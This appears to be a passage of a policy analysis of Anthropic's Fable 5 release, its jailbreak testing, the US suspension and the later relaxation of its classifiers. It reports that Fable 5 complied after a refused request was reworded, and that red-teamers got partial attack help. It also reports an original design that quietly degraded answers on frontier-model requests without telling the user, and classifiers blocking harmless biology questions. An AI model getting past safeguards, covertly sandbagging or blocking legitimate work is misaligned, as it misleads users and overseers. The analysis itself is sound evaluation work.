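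Even the weaker limit applies to a different system, because the public bounty's participants attacked Opus 4.8. It used the same classifier as Fable 5 but a detector trained for Opus 4.8. Participants also had no direct API access, which rules out heavily automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. These caveats, which Anthropic listed, matter a good deal because Anthropic sells Fable 5 through an API and criminals can automate their attacks. The private bounty did test Fable 5, and its 2,000 failed submissions put the limit at 3/2,000, or 0.15% per submission, for people working under similar constraints.

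The assumption of a constant rate is the hardest to defend. It treats an hour of a hobbyist's time like an hour of a specialist's, yet the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got further in days than the whole bounty did. Within a few hours, its testers were getting answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably complete a long task. They were working on changes that might make this possible when Anthropic launched the model. The institute warned that it had needed to adapt its methods, so the time it took does not measure how robust the safeguards are. Still, "no universal jailbreak so far" means less when a capable team stopped partway because it ran out of time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI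 and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers with deeper access had found universal jailbreaks in the company's earlier classifiers.

An outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single requests, even when the partner tried 30 published jailbreak techniques. The institute's testers developed their own techniques and got answers to such requests within hours. The partner's result therefore shows useful resistance to known attacks but is a poor guide to how the model handles new ones.

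I would put more weight on a test that did not come out at zero.

Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful. It gave the attacker up to 400 turns on each short hacking task and let it rewind whenever it was blocked. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 56.6% on Opus 4.8 and 5.4% on Fable 5 (the last two are SC Media's more exact figures). The high scores on the older models are the positive control that Kaur asks for. Anthropic had also chosen tasks that models of that level could usually do, so a failure on Fable 5 reflects the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Although the tasks were mostly simple and Anthropic wrote and ran the test itself, the results are good evidence that the new safeguards are much stronger than the old ones.

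Anthropic wrote in the system card that it expected the classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The institute's partial success after two or three days is consistent with that. But safeguards that hold for several days do not obviously "reliably prevent misuse", and Anthropic published the expectation together with the release, too late for it to serve as a test. Anthropic later acknowledged that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so the company also decided which failures counted.

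### "Yet to develop" and "robust enough"

The hardest point for Anthropic's credibility is what it wrote in the weeks before the release.

| Date (2026) | What Anthropic wrote about safeguards |
|---|---|
| April 7 | It needed to make progress on them |
| May 22 | No company, Anthropic included, had strong enough ones |
| May 28 | It was making swift progress and expected a general release in the coming weeks |
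| June 2 | It had yet to develop the highly robust safeguards it needed |
| June 9 | Its safeguards were robust enough for a general release |

Anthropic made the June 2 statement in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), seven days before it had a product on sale. In it, the company admitted about 150 more organisations to the programme. It wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse, which it and, as far as it knew, every other developer "have yet to develop". It said that making safeguards "both strong and precise enough" was a major challenge because defenders and attackers use the same cyber skills.

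This can be read as a contradiction. Nobody builds and tests a new defence in a week, so either the safeguards existed on June 2 and Anthropic was wrong to deny it, or they did not and Anthropic was wrong to go ahead with the June 9 release.

A more cautious classifier catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless work. On the kinder reading, perhaps Anthropic had hoped for safeguards "precise" enough to stop attackers without blocking legitimate security work, found that it could not yet do both, and settled for stopping attackers.

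The product fits that account well. Fable 5's classifiers block cyber work that could be either offensive or defensive, and Anthropic wrote that it had wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately more conservative at launch. The fallback also limits the harm done when a classifier blocks too much. A biologist whose harmless question trips a classifier gets an answer from Opus 4.8, the model she would have had the week before. The blogger thezvi made the same point in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writing that the alternative to an overcautious Fable 5 was Opus 4.8 all of the time.

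But the kinder reading fits the product better than it fits the June 2 text. The sentence about what Anthropic had "yet to develop" is about robustness, and precision comes up only in the next sentence, as a reason the work is hard. Anthropic had also written on May 22 that no company's safeguards were strong enough, without mentioning precision. Giving up precision can explain why a developer's safeguards annoy people, but the developer still has to explain how they became robust.

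Most likely, the safeguards were nearly finished on June 2 and Anthropic was waiting for test results. Both statements could then be true, if "develop" includes "test". Anthropic had already told customers on May 28 to expect a release within weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) reported. The bounty figures run to June 5. Trajectory Labs needed five days of work to adapt its attack to the launch version of the safeguards, so unless several people shared that work, the launch version existed by about June 4.

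Anthropic did not offer this or any other explanation. Its June 9 announcement describes "the past few months" of improvement and does not mention the statement it made a week earlier. Each statement also suited its occasion, since Anthropic gave the lack of safeguards as the reason for a restricted programme on June 2 and their strength as the reason for a public product on June 9. It would have helped a great deal if Anthropic had added one sentence on June 2 saying that a candidate was in testing and what result would let the company release it.

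### The grounds Anthropic did not rely on

Better safeguards were Anthropic's stated reason for the release. The other four safety grounds would have given it little support.

Anthropic did not argue that it had overestimated the danger, and its own tests suggest that it had not. In one test, models had to write exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, with the browser's outer defences removed. Mythos 5 fully succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also grown more worried about biology. In April it thought the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. In June it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, and it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

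Defenders were not ready either. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and on May 22 it reported how far work on fixing the serious flaws had progressed.

| Open-source flaws rated high or critical | Number by May 22 |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those assessed | 1,587 |
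| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had therefore patched 14% of the flaws they knew about. The 75 patched flaws were about 2% of the nearly 3,900 real flaws of this severity that Anthropic projected the scan would yield. The partners had found more than 10,000 others in their own software, and some press reports combined the two counts. The Hacker News (2026) treated the 6,202 as part of the 10,000, while The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* compared 97 patches with the 10,000. Those patches were for flaws found in the open-source scan, so the comparison makes defenders look slower than they were.

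Anthropic gave fair reasons for the low figure. Its disclosure policy allows maintainers 90 days, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some fixes appear without notice. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. But several volunteer maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Attackers can also use a flaw's public disclosure to write an exploit, and Axios reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to do this for a flaw in the core of Windows. Anthropic released Fable 5 eighteen days after publishing these figures. It wrote on June 2 that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

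The capability was not yet available elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model it had tested, performed worse than both Mythos models on expert hacking tasks. On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Rivals' later scores are hard to compare. Anthropic's product page for a successor, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, notes that the laboratories' scores on one cyber test come from different tasks.

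Even a correct forecast that attackers would soon have such a model would not have justified selling Fable 5. Defenders would need one first, but they could not use Fable 5's hacking skill because its classifiers sent their requests to Opus 4.8, which they could already use. The forecast supports admitting 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in the same post.

The benefits for ordinary software work look real. Stripe, a payments company, reported that Fable 5 took a day to make a change to its code that would have taken a team more than two months. Anthropic chose to publish this customer's account, which included no comparison with Opus 4.8 on the same job. Anthropic's most striking scientific examples, such as speeding up parts of drug design about tenfold, came from Mythos 5. The public could not have repeated them with Fable 5, because it passed most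 biology requests to the weaker model. Anthropic also did not claim to have learned since April that the benefits were larger than it had thought.

### Money and computing capacity

Some observers doubted from the start that danger was the only reason Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. In a draft announcement that it had accidentally made public, the company described the model as very expensive to run and, according to The Information, wrote that it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic left this second condition out of its April announcement.

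Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* gave business reasons for restricting the model, while accepting that the security threat might be real. Anthropic was already short of computing power for its existing customers, and every server running Mythos Preview was unavailable to them. Restricting a model also makes it harder for competitors to copy by training on its answers, which protects the price Anthropic can charge.

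The June release fits this story in several ways. Once Glasswing participants had used their free credits, Anthropic had charged them $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The new models cost $10 and $50, a cut of 60%. A cut of that size is what one would expect if the company had made the model cheaper to run, though a price doesn't directly show what a model costs to run. Anthropic also limited how long subscribers could use Fable 5 without paying extra, citing capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Penn told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

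Limited computing capacity cannot explain everything, though. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model at the same price, so a customer who hacks with one uses about as much computing as a customer who programs with the other. If Anthropic had been worried only about capacity, it would have had no reason to keep Mythos 5 from the public in June or to accept classifiers that irritate paying customers. The danger explains the form of the release much better than capacity does, but the date is harder to explain. If Anthropic needed both safeguards and a cheaper model, it had both by June 9, and outsiders cannot tell which came later.

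Some of the safeguards also benefit Anthropic commercially. After the launch, Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* pointed out that Anthropic had promised some business customers that it would retain none of their data, and that only its word now kept it from training on what it stored. The classifiers that detect requests for help building frontier models are a clearer case. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers who might lack proper safeguards, but those developers are also its competitors. In the original version, Fable 5 would have done worse work on such requests without telling the user. Within two days, Anthropic replaced this with the visible fallback it used elsewhere. Users cannot check a hidden safeguard, and the first version gave customers a reason to wonder what else Anthropic might change without telling them.

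### Who checked, and what Anthropic could undo

The UK AI Security Institute was the most independent of the testers, and it tested the final safeguards. But it had only days to do so, and Anthropic launched without waiting for it to finish. Anthropic published the institute's findings as a passage in its own report. Other reviewers had less evidence to work with. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed how transparent and verifiable the report was, and did not test the models.

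Because Fable 5 runs on hosted services, Anthropic could still restrict or withdraw it. The company promised to update its defences quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak, but it did not say what kind of failure would lead it to suspend the model. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered a suspension.

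## The US government's suspension and reinstatement of Fable 5

The US government's order kept Fable 5 offline for nineteen days. Because the government itself restricted access and later allowed it again, it owed the public an explanation, as a developer would, of why it had thought the model too dangerous and what had changed since.

### From launch to shutdown and back

| Date (2026) | Event |
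|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations |
| June 11 | Amazon shares a report on Fable 5's safeguards with US officials |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic shuts both models down for all users |
| June 26 | Commerce allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
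| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on the Thursday evening to share a report that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that in a 1 p.m. call, officials gave the company 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat without giving details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

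The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to Anthropic replied that officials had presented no details and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about the launch. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Two days earlier, a source close to the company had said only that the government knew of the plan and did not object.

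Mythos 5 came back first. About 200 firms had had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners. Mythos 5 is the version without the cyber safeguards, so he presumably meant the checks on who could use it.

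### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially notify a single company that the company now needs a licence to export something. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

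US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The letter required a licence to export either model or to release it to a foreign person anywhere. It therefore covered an Indian engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Bangalore. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom the company may have needed to fix the problem.

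Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. People sign up with an email address and aren't asked for their citizenship, and cheap software can hide their location, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out. Since the order took effect immediately, Anthropic could comply only by cutting off all users. Commerce seems to have intended this. When Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Lutnick that the letter meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

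It is uncertain whether the law allowed the order. One of the two provisions that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that Anthropic "releases" a model by answering questions with it, because the user never sees the weights or the code. Commerce said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the authority at least plausible. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answers might qualify if they helped someone build software for cyberattacks. A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later,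 after negotiating with Anthropic.

This legal tool also weakened the public evidence. Commerce did not have to publish the letter or explain in it what the danger was, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics. Outsiders could read the text only because Bloomberg obtained it. Officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns, which is as vague as Anthropic's promise in April to release a model when its safeguards were good enough.

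### The dispute over Amazon's evidence

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's report in the days after the shutdown, having received it from Anthropic. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she wrote that the researchers had worked with open-source code containing publicly known flaws and with new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their first request but complied with a differently worded one. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

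The government's best argument concerns what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards, however serious those flaws were. Anthropic had spent two months warning that models of this class were too dangerous to sell without strong safeguards. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's hacking ability from the public, and outsiders had found a gap in them within days. The gaps in GPT-5.5's safeguards don't rebut this argument, because someone who gets past them has only a weaker model to misuse. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. The suspension could also be reversed later, unlike a successful attack.

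The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Fable 5 failed, so it is more credible than a competitor's would have been. However, it isn't clear that Amazon meant to recommend a shutdown. The Financial Times reported that its chief executive had raised broader concerns about frontier models, and an anonymous source told thezvi that the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable 5. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

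Anthropic replied that other models could produce the same results. It repeated the researchers' work and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the researchers' one exploit demonstration. Moussouris said that defenders routinely ask AI for this kind of help and need to be able to. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

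Anthropic also argued that a gap in the safeguards need not expose anything dangerous. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin unusually wide for Fable 5. An attacker can therefore get past the classifiers and still get only harmless or borderline help. Anthropic said the Amazon result was such a case. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it warned that if governments recalled models over every narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release any models, since no company knows how to prevent all such jailbreaks.

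Both arguments are sound as far as they go, but the experiment could not decide between them. Suppose the bypass had opened the model's full hacking ability. The model would have found the easy flaws. If the bypass had opened only routine abilities, the model would have found them too. The ratio

P(easy flaws found | full ability open) / P(easy flaws found | only routine ability open)

is close to 1, so Amazon's result says very little about which of the two had happened. Anthropic's repetition of the work with weaker models shows that the flaws were easy. It does not show what Fable 5 would have done with hard ones.

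An experiment proposed by thezvi could have settled whether the reported technique gives attackers real uplift. It would use real, unpatched code containing a flaw that Mythos found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Testers who don't know where the flaw is would attack the code with Fable 5, using the technique, and others would try with the two weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did better, that would show real uplift. The government ran its own tests, according to the official who spoke to Axios, but that account doesn't include the results.

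On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about what the researchers obtained, but nobody has shown what else they could have. A responsible government might well have asked for a few days' pause to find out. Even thezvi, who thought no jailbreak had taken place, believed Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked, if only for political reasons.

The suspension of Mythos 5 is much harder to defend. Its vetted users already had the hacking abilities that the government feared a bypass might unlock, and they were using them to repair software. The order also shut out the UK AI Security Institute, a foreign body that had been testing Fable 5's safeguards. Semafor's Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the order may have included Mythos 5 because of a suspicion that a China-linked group had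 gained access to it. According to thezvi, The Verge later found that the suspicion came from confusion with a brief incident some weeks earlier.

### What justified the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%. Anthropic added that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

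Without the number of attempts and how much they varied, "over 99%" is hard to interpret. An attacker can also try again. If 1% of attempts succeed and each is independent of the last, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99^*n*,

or 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. In practice, an account that triggers hundreds of blocks should attract attention, so Anthropic's monitoring matters as much as the classifier does. The figure also covers only the technique in the report. It gives no estimate of how the safeguards would do against the next one.

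The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, checked the changes. Anthropic's engineers had gone to Washington to show that they had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) told them that the first changes were not good enough, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. This rejection is the most reassuring detail of the reinstatement because it suggests that the review was more than a formality, but the account comes from an unnamed official whose government had an interest in looking thorough.

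Anthropic gave a rather different impression. It wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The statement does not explain why, if the old safeguards were that strong, the government kept the model offline until Anthropic changed them. Perhaps CAISI thought the system was strong overall and wanted one gap closed. The statement also includes no test results. CAISI had no commercial stake in Fable 5, but it belongs to the department that had ordered the shutdown and was negotiating its end.

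Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that it could test both before a broad release. The company would also report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, described commitments of this kind as given in exchange for lifting the licence requirement. They may well make future releases safer, but most of them have no bearing on whether Fable 5 was safe to reinstate. A government that makes them a condition of reinstatement invites the suspicion that it wanted concessions as well as a repair.

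| Subject | What the public could read | What it had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass | Summaries by Anthropic and Moussouris | What the government's own tests found |
| Weaker models matching the result | The names of the models | How often each one succeeded, and with how much help |
| The new classifier | "Over 99%" of cases blocked | The number and variety of attempts |
| CAISI's verdict | One sentence written by Anthropic | The methods, the results and the reasons for rejecting the first changes |
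| The decision to lift the controls | Short statements from Lutnick and Anthropic's list of promises | What standard the model had to meet |

Anthropic warned that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. If the technique yielded only routine defensive help, as Anthropic claimed, the company had made its product worse to stop something harmless. Blocking that one technique was a modest remedy if it exposed a serious weakness, as the government claimed. Neither side had to change its account of the danger for the model to be reinstated, and the public never learned which account was correct.

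Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the return in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was the ambiguity of "jailbreak", which can mean anything from a harmless answer that a classifier should have blocked to a method that unlocks all of a model's attack capabilities. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

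- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A method that is already public gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets zero.

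The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

The calculated level is a minimum. An assessor may raise it, for instance because nobody can fix the weakness soon or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another, but may not lower it. This is a sensible rule for a company grading its own failures, because lowering the level would be the most tempting use of discretion. However, whoever assigns the four scores can still keep the total low.

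Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the score is zero because every scanner already detects it. This does not break the rule against lowering a score, which applies only within a single assessment. A later assessment uses the tools available by then as its baseline.

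The approach makes sense for measuring uplift, but it is circular, like any argument based on what is available elsewhere. Each time a developer releases a stronger model, jailbreaks of all the other models count as less severe, even if attackers as a group are becoming more dangerous.

The scale would not have resolved the dispute in June either. By Anthropic's figures, Amazon's technique gave an attacker no capability gain, so it would be rated CJS-0 regardless of the other three axes. An official who believed the technique could unlock the model's full abilities would give it a high score. The two sides would make some progress by arguing about capability gain instead of the word "jailbreak", but they would still need the experiment with hard flaws.

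The scale's usefulness also depends on the response attached to each level. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It did not promise to suspend the model. The draft also does not name a level at which a government should step in, although Anthropic proposed the scale partly because there was no agreed threshold for government action.

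### Rules for the next decision

President Trump had signed an executive order on government access to new AI models ten days before the shutdown. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model", and could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests, so outsiders cannot check whether a model qualifies.

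This framework did not yet exist when Anthropic launched Fable 5, although sources told Fox Business that the government had described the launch as the order's first test case. The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing requirement. Commerce then imposed one under export law, which that provision does not restrict. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". It soon affected OpenAI. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that, at the administration's request, OpenAI first offered its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved.

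The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House on July 23 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In June the House science committee advanced a separate bill by Obernolte that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law.

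In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

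To get a blocking order, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm the order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because evaluators would not need a licence or have to meet any standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI without letting Commerce set its own safety standards. Hashim did think its provisions on company security,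 models that escape containment and automated AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

The draft looks like a response to the June shutdown. A court applying its threshold would almost certainly have rejected a shutdown based on Amazon's report, because known and planted flaws that a much weaker model can also find do not threaten 50 lives. But the same threshold would block a precautionary pause to find out how serious a bypass is, because nobody could yet show that a catastrophe is imminent. In an essay published days before the shutdown, Amodei had asked for a stronger measure that would let the government block models that third-party assessment finds to "present unacceptable risks". After the criticism in October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

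None of this was close to becoming law by early autumn. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a September committee vote on the act and for new language on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

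## Loosening after release: fewer blocked requests and access for vetted users

Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter cyber classifier than at launch, and it still sent nearly every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic gradually relaxed these limits over the next four months.

| Date (2026) | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Fable 5's biology classifier lets through far more everyday questions |
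| August 21 | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code through a separate product |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, and some businesses can use it without Anthropic keeping their data |
| October 6 | Vetted security workers can apply for three levels of access, which include Mythos 5.1 |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 go on sale at a lower price |

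Some of these changes allowed more kinds of requests for everyone, while others relaxed the limits only for users Anthropic had vetted.

### The biology classifier

An outside tester who publishes as seconds0 tried Fable 5's launch classifier on 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a public set of exams, 15 in each subject. The classifier blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. It blocked none of the questions in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, but 11 of the 15 in virology and all 15 in high-school biology. The four-question difference between those last two could be chance, but the classifier clearly wasn't separating high-school biology from virology.

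Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had blocked almost all biology requests on purpose, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. This supports the kinder reading of the June launch, at least for biology, that Anthropic gave up precision to release the model sooner. Precision is hard in this field because much of the work is dual-use, meaning it can serve good or harmful ends. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

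For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, spelling out harmless uses. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, wrote new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to another model. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results or study for a biology course, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, a newer fallback model.

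Anthropic published much less about dangerous requests. It said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but did not report how often it triggered.

### Why the 85% says nothing about missed dangers

Suppose, with invented numbers, users send 100,000 biology requests in a week and 100 of them are dangerous. The old classifier blocks 40,000 harmless requests and 98 dangerous ones. The developer then replaces it with classifier A or classifier B.

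| | Old classifier | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 40,000 | 5,917 | 5,965 |
| Dangerous requests blocked | 98 | 98 | 50 |
| Total fallbacks | 40,098 | 6,015 | 6,015 |
| Reduction in fallbacks | | 85% | 85% |
| Dangerous requests let through | 2 | 2 | 50 |

The developer could announce 85% fewer fallbacks with either classifier. Classifier A has become better at recognising harmless questions, while Classifier B has only become more lenient and lets through 25 times as many dangerous requests as before.

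In general, with *H* harmless requests and *D* dangerous ones, a classifier that blocks a fraction *f* of the first and a fraction *r* of the second produces

fallbacks = *H* × *f* + *D* × *r*

missed dangers = *D* × (1 − *r*).

Because *D* is tiny compared with *H*, the number of fallbacks depends almost entirely on *f*. In the example, if the old classifier had caught no dangerous requests, total fallbacks would have been only 0.24% lower.

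Anthropic has strong reasons to avoid classifier B, and it says it checked. Outsiders can't check, because only one of the two rates is easy to measure. Anyone with an account can estimate the false positive rate using a public exam. To estimate the rate of missed dangers, a tester needs a collection of dangerous biology questions, experts who can judge the answers, and the developer's permission to ask the questions.

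The August change also narrowed the safety margin of blocked harmless requests that Anthropic had cited in its defence after Amazon's report. Anthropic's diagram of the update shows the boundary moving through this margin towards the dual-use requests. With less margin, an attacker who fools the classifier by the same amount gets closer to something dangerous. The better classifier may also be harder to fool, which would compensate, but again, only a test of which dangerous requests the classifier misses could show this.

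### Fable 5.1 and the search for software flaws

On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, a stronger model with looser cyber limits. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new cyber safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Later, the announcement describes the change as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and interventions include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. The baseline is the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic had tightened in July, so part of the improvement may only undo that tightening.

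Another part of the drop in blocked requests comes from a change in the rules. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, which it did not allow Fable 5 to do. Requests that Anthropic deliberately blocked in August and permits in September no longer count as blocks, even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders.

Anthropic reasons that people who search source code for flaws are mostly defenders. Attackers more often have only the compiled program that a company ships, and Fable 5.1 still refuses to search compiled programs. It also sends requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit writing to weaker models. But attackers can read open-source code as easily as anyone else, and as of May, open-source maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

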